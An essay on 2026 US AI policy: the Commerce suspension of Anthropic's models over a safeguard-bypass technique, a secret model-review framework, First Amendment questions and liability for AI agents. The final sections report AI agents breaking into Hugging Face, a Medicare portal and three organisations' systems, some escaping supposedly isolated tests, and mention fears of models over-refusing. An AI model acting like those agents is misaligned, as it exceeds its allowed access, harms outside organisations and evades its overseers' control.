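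Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. Researchers from Commerce's testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, thought both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, tell officials quickly about serious weaknesses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the two weeks' work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

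The pressure produced a safer filter, at least against this technique. It also secured commitments to the government that the June order had left optional for developers. Anthropic says some of these were already part of its work with the government, but a company whose main product is switched off is in a poor position to refuse the rest.

### Customer by customer

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI not to release its next model, GPT-5.6, widely at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The stated reason was security, and officials were still building the framework for testing new models.

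Altman told staff in a memo on 25 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview, according to The Information. Quartz (2026) reports that the first group consisted of 20 partners. SAN reports that Lutnick had personally pressed Altman to get other agencies' agreement before even this limited release. Altman hoped a wider release would follow a couple of weeks later, and told staff that he did not want to work this way in the long term.

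OpenAI could legally have refused. But Commerce had sent its letter to Anthropic less than two weeks earlier, and OpenAI could see what might happen if it said no. The Rhode Island commission's letters about obscene books had worked in much the same way, although the officials who wrote to OpenAI are not known to have threatened it. Officials examined the model and also chose individual customers, a power the licensers of 1662 did not have over a book once they had approved it.

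### The framework nobody outside could read

The sixty days ran out on 1 August. The White House announced that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). This gave large developers an advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan 2026) reports that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the document published.

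On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the legal authority for it, and the names of those taking part. It sued on 1 September. The White House replied that national security tests might involve classified information. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* added that even unclassified material was not something "we are going to broadcast".

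On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of these records, which is the best public evidence of what the framework involves. One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cited when asked for the legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI developers naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

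The earliest of those messages is dated 25 June, the day of Altman's memo, and the latest 17 September, so officials were still clearing customers long after the GPT-5.6 preview began. The government's grounds for secrecy include grave damage to national security and the confidentiality of developers' customer lists. Confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold the rules, though it is a reasonable one for withholding customers' names. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

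By then the President was emphasising a different approach. On 29 September he and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, which he described as self-policing. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, and that a new government task force was considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the companies set some deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. Neither the accord nor the deadlines require a company to get approval for a release, and the accord did not repeal the June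 order.

### The critics

FIRE, a free-speech group, called the directive's controls "a prior restraint or a licensing system" in *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), published in its newsletter, The Eternally Radical Idea. (Whether releasing a model counts as speech is a separate question.) It also complained that the government had disclosed neither the threat nor the statute it was relying on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that officials had acted without clear and fair standards and had spared other models with similar abilities. It accepted that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules, but not a restriction on one company. Protect Democracy wants rigorous testing of frontier models, but its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the public cannot trust an administration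 with a record of punishing companies to do the testing in secret.

All three suspected retaliation or saw it as a danger. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She permanently blocked the designation (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*).

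That ruling makes the suspicion about June reasonable, but it concerned a different department and a different act. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right about Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models in the same way. However, the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and officials lifted the controls after a technical fix. They also asked OpenAI to hold back a model in the same month, which is probably the strongest evidence that they were worried about the models themselves. Because officials published neither a standard nor their reasons, outsiders can't compare the two cases to settle the matter.

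Brown adds that the directive left Americans free to use a supposed cyber weapon while denying it to citizens of allied countries. This is a fair criticism of the policy, but it may be weak evidence of motive, because export law gave the Commerce Department power over foreigners only. She also argues that the June order's rejection of licensing is worthless if officials can restrict any unreviewed model as soon as it alarms them.

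Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days before the letter came, with outside assessment of the risks and protection against political favouritism. Brown thinks it naive to expect any such process to stay neutral, and the Commons made a similar point about licensers in 1695. A statute cannot remove that danger, but it can require the government to give reasons and let a company challenge them. Anthropic won against the Pentagon because it could put the government's stated reasons before a judge.

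### Compared with the licenser of 1662

| | Licensing Act 1662 | China's filing system | Directive of 12 June 2026 | American review framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Churchmen, judges or ministers, according to subject | The internet regulator | The Commerce Department | The NSA sets the threshold; officials help choose early users |
| Standard | Faith, Church, government and good manners | Published risks and pass marks | None published | Classified test; unpublished rules |
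| Speed | No deadline | None in the Measures; one company reported months | Immediate; lifted after 18 days | Up to 30 days' access before release to partners |
| Appeal | None under the Act | None in the Measures | A lawsuit, with limited review | No enforceable rights under the order |
| Release without permission | A crime | Officials can order the service to stop | A breach of export law | Lawful |

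The American officials are better qualified than the English press licensers were. The NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than the Bishop of London's nominee knew about astronomy, and experts can at least partly measure a model's dangerous abilities. That advantage shrinks when officials also choose the customers, because no test of the model can show which bank deserves to have it first.

The Licensing Act of 1662 was more open than the American framework of late 2026. The Act's standard was vague, but any printer could read it, and the licenser's name appeared at the front of the book. Chinese developers can also read their pass marks, even if officials do not always explain a failure. An American developer outside the framework could read neither the rules nor the threshold at which they applied. There is a good reason to classify the test itself, because a published version would show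 attackers what to look for, but that does not explain why the government also kept its legal authority secret.

With the directive of 12 June, Commerce in practice exercised a power to suspend, but without the hearing that usually comes before an injunction. It wrote the letter, judged the evidence and decided when to lift the suspension. Legion could sue, but Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the law under which courts ordinarily review government agencies, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers altogether. The government ended the dispute in less than three weeks, faster than a lawsuit could have, by negotiating with Anthropic, which was not a party to Legion's suit.

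The 2026 suspension also cut off hundreds of millions of people within hours, because both models ran on computers Anthropic controlled. No licenser's order could have withdrawn a book this way, since the king's messengers could do little about copies already sold. If Anthropic had released an open-weight model instead, the same letter could have stopped it from distributing more copies but could not have recalled those already downloaded.

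## Would a court treat approval of AI models as a prior restraint?

In its lawsuit over the suspension of Anthropic's models, Legion did not ask the court to decide whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the policy writer Dean Ball asking which cases would best show that making, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and who outside the AI companies could bring them.

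Blackstone's rule has the most legal force under the First Amendment. If releasing a model is ordinary commerce, Congress can require approval, as it does for medicines, and a court will ask for little more than a sensible reason. If it is speech, the court will start by presuming that the requirement is unconstitutional. An approval rule could affect the source code used to train and run a model, the weights that training produces, the model's outputs, and research papers about how it works. Courts may not treat all of these the same way.

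### Source code

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Federal law classed encryption software as a munition, so he needed an arms-export licence. He sued, telling the court he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm" or present it at conferences, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting AI. The trial court agreed that the licensing rules were a prior restraint.

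In May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, upheld that decision by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion with too few safeguards. It stressed that it was not holding that all software is speech. Mark and Scher read the ruling as denying protection to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, but the majority left that question open.

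The Ninth Circuit's May 1999 ruling for Bernstein binds no court, although people still cite it as proof that code is speech, because the court withdrew it that September when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government then relaxed its export rules, the court sent the case back to the trial judge, and the rehearing never took place. Mark and Scher also say that the ruling does not bind, but their reason is that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it.

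Two other appeals courts soon held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, even though the program was expressive. Mark and Scher conclude that the algorithms for training a model are probably protected, because people write them in readable text and discuss them in graduate courses. They suspect that a company's private code has a weaker claim than a student's published work.

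### Weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, because engineers do not discuss these trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers instruct a machine, not a person. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architect expresses something in the design but cannot claim freedom of speech for the lift shafts. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, also distinguishes source code from weights.

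*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* appeared in Lawfare while California was considering a safety bill that its governor later vetoed. It argues that model weights fail the Supreme Court's test for whether conduct communicates something. The test requires that a person mean to convey a particular message and that the audience be likely to understand it, but nobody writes weights or can read them. The article also argues that a state may restrict weights because of what they do, just as it can ban fires in a dry year even though protesters will then be unable to burn effigies.

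The fact that nobody can read weights proves less than these writers suggest. Nobody can read the numbers in a digital music file either, yet a law requiring official permission to distribute recordings would plainly restrict speech. They could answer that a recording reproduces a song somebody chose to perform, whereas weights can produce almost any text, including much that nobody has thought of. That is a good answer, but it means that whether weights count as speech depends partly on whether their outputs do. Lawfare has also published the opposing view, that language models are models of "pure speech" and deserve the strongest protection.

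Court rulings on model weights will not settle cases like Anthropic's, in which the government restricted who could use a model and receive its answers.

### Outputs

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the policy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) makes two arguments that the First Amendment protects the outputs of AI models. The first is that people have a right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipient's rights, so Barthold reasons that it does not matter whether a chatbot has rights of its own. The second is that developers, like newspaper editors, make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails.

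In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024), the law professor Eugene Volokh accepts both arguments but finds the one about listeners stronger. He adds that people use models to produce their own speech, much as they use cameras.

The Lawfare article argues in reply that outputs are not anybody's messages. ChatGPT, for example, can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which its engineers almost certainly know nothing. The law professor Peter Salib would give outputs the weaker protection that the law gives to tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers. Four Supreme Court justices have also expressed doubts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, Justice Barrett asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts are hateful.

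The two sides agree about the easiest cases. The Lawfare writers accept that a state could not forbid chatbots to criticise the government, and Volokh accepts that ordinary exceptions to free speech, such as defamation, apply to chatbots too. What officials test for may therefore matter more than whether outputs in general are speech. China's regulator checks chatbots for political subversion, and an American copy of that system would almost certainly fail in court. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network restricts no opinion. Instructions for making a biological weapon are a harder case, because they are dangerous but are still words, and Mark and Scher expect courts to treat them as speech.

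### Approval with safeguards

Mark and Scher separate "classic" prior restraints, which forbid someone to publish particular material, from "administrative" ones, which require a licence. They think courts would probably let the government require approval of models, even if models are speech, if the system had clear standards, prompt decisions and review by a court, and the government had to justify each refusal. The Supreme Court required much the same of film censors in *Freedman*. Licensing is now the easier kind of restraint to defend, although Blackstone objected to it, but the licenser he objected to had no deadline and answered to no court.

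Making the government justify a refusal would also make AI approval very different from drug approval, in which the company has to show that its product is safe. If officials had to prove a model dangerous in order to refuse it, they might have to approve one that nobody yet understood, and many supporters of approval want it specifically for such models.

Officials would not need all these safeguards if their rule were content-neutral, meaning it did not depend on what anyone said. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could require permits for large events in its parks without following *Freedman*'s procedure. A content-neutral rule has to serve an important public interest, and courts have accepted interests as ordinary as highway safety. If the rule depends on content, the government must show that it serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than it needs to.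 Few laws survive this test, which is called strict scrutiny.

Mark and Scher admit that safety tests for language models might count as content-based, because the tests consist largely of text. Training a model to pass them can also change what it says about unrelated subjects, so a developer could complain that the state was indirectly editing its product.

Mark and Scher think approval could survive strict scrutiny anyway, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to foreign organisations the government had designated as terrorist. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent, so they infer that it could also restrict a model because of harms that have not yet happened, such as help with biological weapons. But the law in *Holder* made the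 teaching a crime without requiring teachers to submit their lessons to an official for approval. The case therefore gives stronger support for punishing speech because of a future danger than for requiring permission to speak.

Their conclusions also need some caution because the subject was outside the expertise of the team that supervised the project. Mark (2025) says this in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a summary of the project, and describes the project as a starting point for later work. According to the paper, administrative law would probably be a bigger obstacle to approval than the First Amendment. Congress would have to pass a new statute, and agencies might write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

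Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any system that licenses them. This seems sensible, because lawmakers could then act without predicting how courts will rule. If a court later decided that weights were speech, it would have less reason to strike the system down, and if it decided they were not, developers would still have some protection against arbitrary officials. The drawback is that officials would find it harder to refuse a model on suspicion.

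The American government did not follow this advice in 2026. The June directive never appeared in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the later framework covered, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A developer challenging the framework as a prior restraint would probably have to show that officials had pressured it to take part, as the Rhode Island commission had pressured the book distributor.

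### Research papers

A scientific paper is undoubtedly speech, but some people who want to control dangerous AI would let the government classify research, as it classifies nuclear weapon designs. Mark and Scher think an order to stop a researcher from publishing would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to meet the demanding test from the Pentagon Papers case. The *Progressive* injunction is the nearest precedent, but it binds no other court, and the judge there already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. In 2025, Mark and Scher thought nobody had yet shown that AI could cause comparable destruction.

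Punishing researchers afterwards is also risky, because a public trial may reveal more of the secret. Mark and Scher report that, for this reason, officials often deal with leaks through administrative penalties or drop the case.

Scientists can also keep results to themselves. In 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists held back several papers, including one with a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. No court has to approve this kind of secrecy, but it fails as soon as one person who knows the result decides to publish. On Mark and Scher's view of the law, a government could fairly easily stop a company from releasing a model's weights, but would struggle to suppress a paper explaining how to build a similar model.

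### Free speech also limits liability

Newman's *The AI Attenuation Problem*, a 2025 article by a law student, compares Barrett's question about machine decisions with the legal problems that printing caused in England. Its history starts long before 1695, with royal grants of exclusive printing rights, which protected printers rather than authors, and then Henry VIII's proclamation of 1538, the first major attempt to license the English press. An AI developer is in some ways like those printers, since the law may hold it responsible for words it did not compose. Unlike the developer, though, a printer had set the type and could have read the page.

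The Advocates' *Freedom First*, a statement from a libertarian group, is closer to the Commons' first reason for dropping the Licensing Act. It argues that laws on fraud, consumer protection and civil rights already cover harms from AI, so legislators should enforce those laws before creating new powers. It also objects to AI regulation on First Amendment grounds. That objection may also apply to some of the existing laws, because the First Amendment limits liability for speech as well as licensing.

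In *Smith v. California* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that held booksellers liable for obscene books they might never have read, as John Almon had been held liable for his magazine. The Court reasoned that booksellers facing such liability would stock fewer books, and the public would lose lawful books along with the obscene ones. Barthold applies this reasoning to AI developers, who could avoid liability by making their models refuse many harmless questions. If a model's outputs are speech, strict liability for them would be hard to defend.

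A court has already considered whether a chatbot's output is speech, in a lawsuit for damages. The mother of a teenager who killed himself after talking to a chatbot sued its maker, Character Technologies. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, saying that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Barthold thinks this was plainly wrong. The case later settled, so no appeals court considered it.

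Volokh expects the usual rules of libel to apply. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant is an embezzler. The developer has published a libel even if only that employer reads it, and a general warning that the model makes mistakes is no defence. A private person may need to prove only negligence, for instance by showing that the developer could reasonably have designed the model to avoid the error. A public official would have to meet the *Sullivan* test of knowledge or recklessness. Volokh suggests that the official could first tell the developer about the mistake. If the developer then took no reasonable steps to stop the model from repeating the mistake, it would know that its model was spreading a falsehood.

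Giving notice works for libels because a model may repeat them and the victim can complain. It would do little good if a model gave somebody working instructions for a weapon, since one answer might be enough to cause harm. According to the Lawfare article, the Supreme Court would probably let states restrict such instructions, as it does with speech that forms part of a crime. The case for liability is stronger still when a model acts instead of advising. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital can sue over the break-in, and a court is unlikely to accept that the agent's commands were protected speech.

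## What would liability in place of approval look like, and how has it worked so far?

Suppose a company that compares medical prices tells an AI agent, a program that works through a task without a person directing each step, to collect hospitals' fees. The agent gets into one hospital's network and wipes the system that schedules operations. The hospital cancels surgery for three days, spends $2 million on repairs, and sues. It has no contract with the company or the agent's developer. Its chances against the developer depend on whether the court applies negligence or one of two kinds of strict liability.

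### What the hospital would have to prove

Under negligence, the hospital must show that the developer owed it a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so, and caused the damage as a result. Carelessness is usually hard to prove. According to Lawfare, courts listen to experts, treat the breach of a safety law as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and give much weight to an industry's own standards. But AI developers have few settled standards. According to Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care a software developer should meet. The hospital would also need the developer's internal test results, which it could usually demand only after a judge had let the case go ahead. And many American courts do not award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, so the hospital might have to argue that wiped records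 are damaged property.

American courts developed strict product liability in the middle of the twentieth century, when factories had replaced workshops and buyers could no longer judge how things were made. Justice Roger Traynor, quoted in a Lawfare article on that history, wrote that manufacturing processes were usually "inaccessible to or beyond the ken of the general public". Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. This would help a hospital that cannot examine how a model works, but the hospital would still have to prove that the agent was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the damage.

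A product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. In a design case, the maker can often reply that no practical safer design existed. The two sides then argue about much the same tests and safeguards as they would in a negligence case, so strict product liability is often less strict than it sounds.

Lawyers also disagree about whether an AI system is a product. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, written for the free-speech group FIRE, Tone (2026) describes two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia. They sued the publisher and lost, because the court held that product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book. Tone thinks product liability should not cover a chatbot's answers either, but accepts that an AI agent's break-in causes the tangible sort of damage that ordinary liability law was designed for.

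Product liability also applies only to those who sell or supply a product. OpenAI says the worst break-in by its agents in 2026 mainly involved a research model that it used only internally. If a model like that had damaged the hospital during a test, the hospital would probably have had no product liability claim.

The hospital might do better with the third kind of liability, for abnormally dangerous activities. People who blast rock with dynamite must pay for the damage however careful they were, because no amount of care guarantees where the debris will land. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI belongs in this category, since its developers say that no safeguard is perfect. Desai also makes the comparison with explosives in *'Strict liability'* (November 2026), and argues that strict liability would move the risk from the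 public to the companies hoping to make fortunes from AI. The hospital would need to show that the agent caused the damage, and that the damage was of the kind that makes the activity dangerous, but it would not have to prove carelessness or a defect.

But a judge would first have to put AI in the same legal class as dynamite. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* lists the six factors that American courts consider: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and how much the community values it. A price-comparison agent would probably fail the test of how common the activity is, because so many businesses use agents. But only a few organisations reduce a model's safeguards to test its ability to break into computers. The hospital would therefore have a stronger claim if the agent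 had escaped from such a test than if an ordinary customer had been using it.

The hospital could also try the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which lets victims sue for losses of at least $5,000. But the access must be intentional, and *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, notes that intention is hard to attribute to a company that didn't know what its agent was doing.

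Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would solve this problem by dropping the question of intention. Where the law requires a person to have acted knowingly or recklessly, they would ask whether those who designed, maintained or used the AI had taken reasonable care. They argue that the law requires proof of a guilty mind mainly so that fear of liability does not deter people from lawful conduct, and that a program feels no such fear. But its developer can, just as the Supreme Court recognised that booksellers could in *Smith v. California*. This objection is weaker for break-ins than for speech, because the public loses little if developers become nervous about agents that enter other people's computers.

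People who favour liability disagree about how strict it should be. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, sees the need for victims to prove negligence as a serious gap in current law, and would apply strict liability and allow wider punitive damages. Another Lawfare article defends negligence because it makes courts examine the people who build AI systems. In its view, strict liability lets engineers distance themselves from the harm by treating it as a fault in the technology. That is a fair point about blame, but a hospital that sued for negligence would have to pay for the examination, and might still lose if it could not find out what the engineers knew.

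### Why rely on liability instead of approval?

Few people who want developers to pay for harm say that payment should replace approval. DT Next's *Product liability*, an editorial of October 2026, calls liability "an incomplete answer", though a powerful one that is already law. The libertarian group The Advocates comes closer to rejecting approval, since it would rely on existing laws first. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for AI in 2023, but by September 2026 he was campaigning on the principle "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He attacked letting companies help write the rules, which is not an objection to licensing itself.

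The first argument for preferring liability to approval is that a developer knows more about its model than a regulator does. The developer has its own test results and the staff who built the model, while an official sees what the developer hands over and has a few weeks to study it. If the developer has to pay for harm, it has a reason to use what it knows, and it can fix a problem without first persuading a regulator that the problem exists.

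A developer can know more than officials and still fail to look for the danger, as Massengill did. According to reporting that Porcaro cites, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, which had by then gone to the FBI. Strict liability deals with this problem better than negligence, because the developer pays for harm from dangers it failed to look for as well as those it found. Under negligence, it can argue to a jury that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

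Liability also does not require officials to predict what will go wrong. A model could pass the cyberattack test in the American review framework and still encourage a teenager to kill himself, the kind of harm many families have sued over. A court starts with an injury that has already happened, so it can deal with harms that nobody predicted.

Requiring approval before release also does not prevent accidents during testing. Several of the incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing models, before they would have needed approval. A legislature could require approval for tests as well, but officials would then have to supervise laboratories' daily work, which is a much bigger job than examining a finished model. Liability applies to tests as much as to products on sale, at least if the court does not require a sale.

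Approval also causes delay, whereas under liability the developer of a harmless model can release it the day it is ready and never pays anything. Ridpath complained that licensing delayed news, and Anthropic's customers had reason to make the same complaint in June 2026. But a developer does not know for certain that its model is harmless, and fear of a lawsuit may slow the developer down too. Hyperdimensional warns that liability could bring the dynamism of American software to a "dramatic halt". Tone, like Barthold, expects developers to make their models refuse too much, and thinks useful advice about health and household repairs would be among the first things lost.

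Neither writer estimates how large these drawbacks would be, and they would vary with the rule. Liability for everything a chatbot says would make developers cautious about almost every conversation, while liability for break-ins would affect far less of what people use AI for.

Relying on liability still requires technical judgement. In a negligence case, Porcaro points out, judges and juries might have to make sense of the latest research to decide what reasonable care was. They would probably be worse at this than the National Security Agency. Strict liability for dangerous activities largely avoids the question of reasonable care, which is a good reason to prefer it if the aim is to manage without expert officials.

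### Laws and bills

Dickinson Wright reported that the United States had no federal statute on liability for AI agents as of early November 2026. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin had introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products. According to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, the act would let people bring product liability claims when an AI system harms them.

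After the break-ins of 2026, Hawley described a new bill on AI agents in a newspaper article on 29 September and at a Senate hearing the next day, where he gave the example of an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room. On 1 October he and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the act would make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

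The Hawley-Murphy bill is milder than the strict liability that Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, describes Hawley as pressing for. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused damage. A hacked hospital, for example, would no longer have to prove that the developer meant its agent to break in, but it would still have to show that the safeguards were unreasonable. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting these offences. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would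 have to develop responsibly or face prison.

A week later Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The hospital is a third party because it never used the agent. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the same day the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks.

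New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 is the strictest of these proposals, but it would not help the hospital. According to the National Law Review, it would classify chatbots as products and make their providers liable for any injury to a user, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. The bill does not specify whether the user must prove a defect, as New Jersey law now requires. If no proof is needed, a provider might owe damages to anyone harmed by a conversation, a stricter rule than the one for cars. Legislators introduced the bill on 5 October 2026 and a committee approved it two weeks later, but neither house had passed it when the article appeared.

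The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its revised Product Liability Directive, as Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) notes, expressly applies strict liability to software and AI. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Claimants must still prove a defect, but a court may presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot do so for property they use solely for work. If an operation went wrong because of the agent, the patient might have a claim under the directive, but the hospital would not.

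A second European proposal would have helped the hospital more. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European businesses that suffer damage from an AI agent therefore mostly have to rely on ordinary national law.

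Companies are trying to settle the question by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms bind the price-comparison company, but not the hospital, which never agreed to them. If the terms let the developer recover from its customer what it had paid to the hospital, though, the customer could still bear the loss in the end.

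### *Garcia* and the suits that followed

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* shows how far existing law can reach without a new statute. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of Character's chatbots. Loughran and Jones, in *Artificial intelligence on trial*, call the case the first to allege bodily injury from talking to an AI chatbot.

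The companies argued that the chatbot was a service, so product liability did not apply. In May 2025 the judge let the product claims go ahead because they concerned alleged faults in the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not just what the chatbot had said. She also let claims proceed against Google as a supplier of technology, which matters to developers whose models other companies build into their products.

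The case ended after a settlement in January 2026, before anyone decided whether the app was defective. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling resolved. Mondaq's *AI Product Liability* says that the court treated the app as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that this question remained open. The second description seems safer, because the judge decided only whether the claims could continue, and her ruling does not bind other courts.

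In August 2026 Tone cited a tracker that had counted nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States. Several concern suicide. In one, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine say that ChatGPT made him emotionally dependent on it and gave him instructions for killing himself. Similar claims against OpenAI are pending together in a San Francisco court. A Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a blood clot in the lungs. The widow of a man shot dead at Florida State University says that the suspect used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The insurer Nippon Life wants OpenAI to reimburse it for dealing with meritless court papers that someone wrote with ChatGPT's help.

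The widow and the insurer are closest to the hospital's position, because neither was using the chatbot they blame. But in both of their cases a person chose to act on what ChatGPT produced, and OpenAI can argue that this person caused the harm. In the hospital's case, no person had to act on the agent's output before it affected the records. The hospital might therefore find it easier to show that the AI caused the damage, if it could identify the AI.

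### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 AI agents broke into other people's computers, though no hospital is known to have lost its records. The largest attack was on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents carried it out. In Australia, an OpenAI agent looking for public health data entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a detailed timeline. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet.

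| Where the agents got in | When | How it came out | Penalty reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic announced it on 30 July; two of the three had not known until Anthropic told them | None |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | OpenAI had logged it by 12 August and told the government on 10 September | None |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible | None |

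Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). An OpenAI executive apologised to members of parliament in October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The company says it has found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

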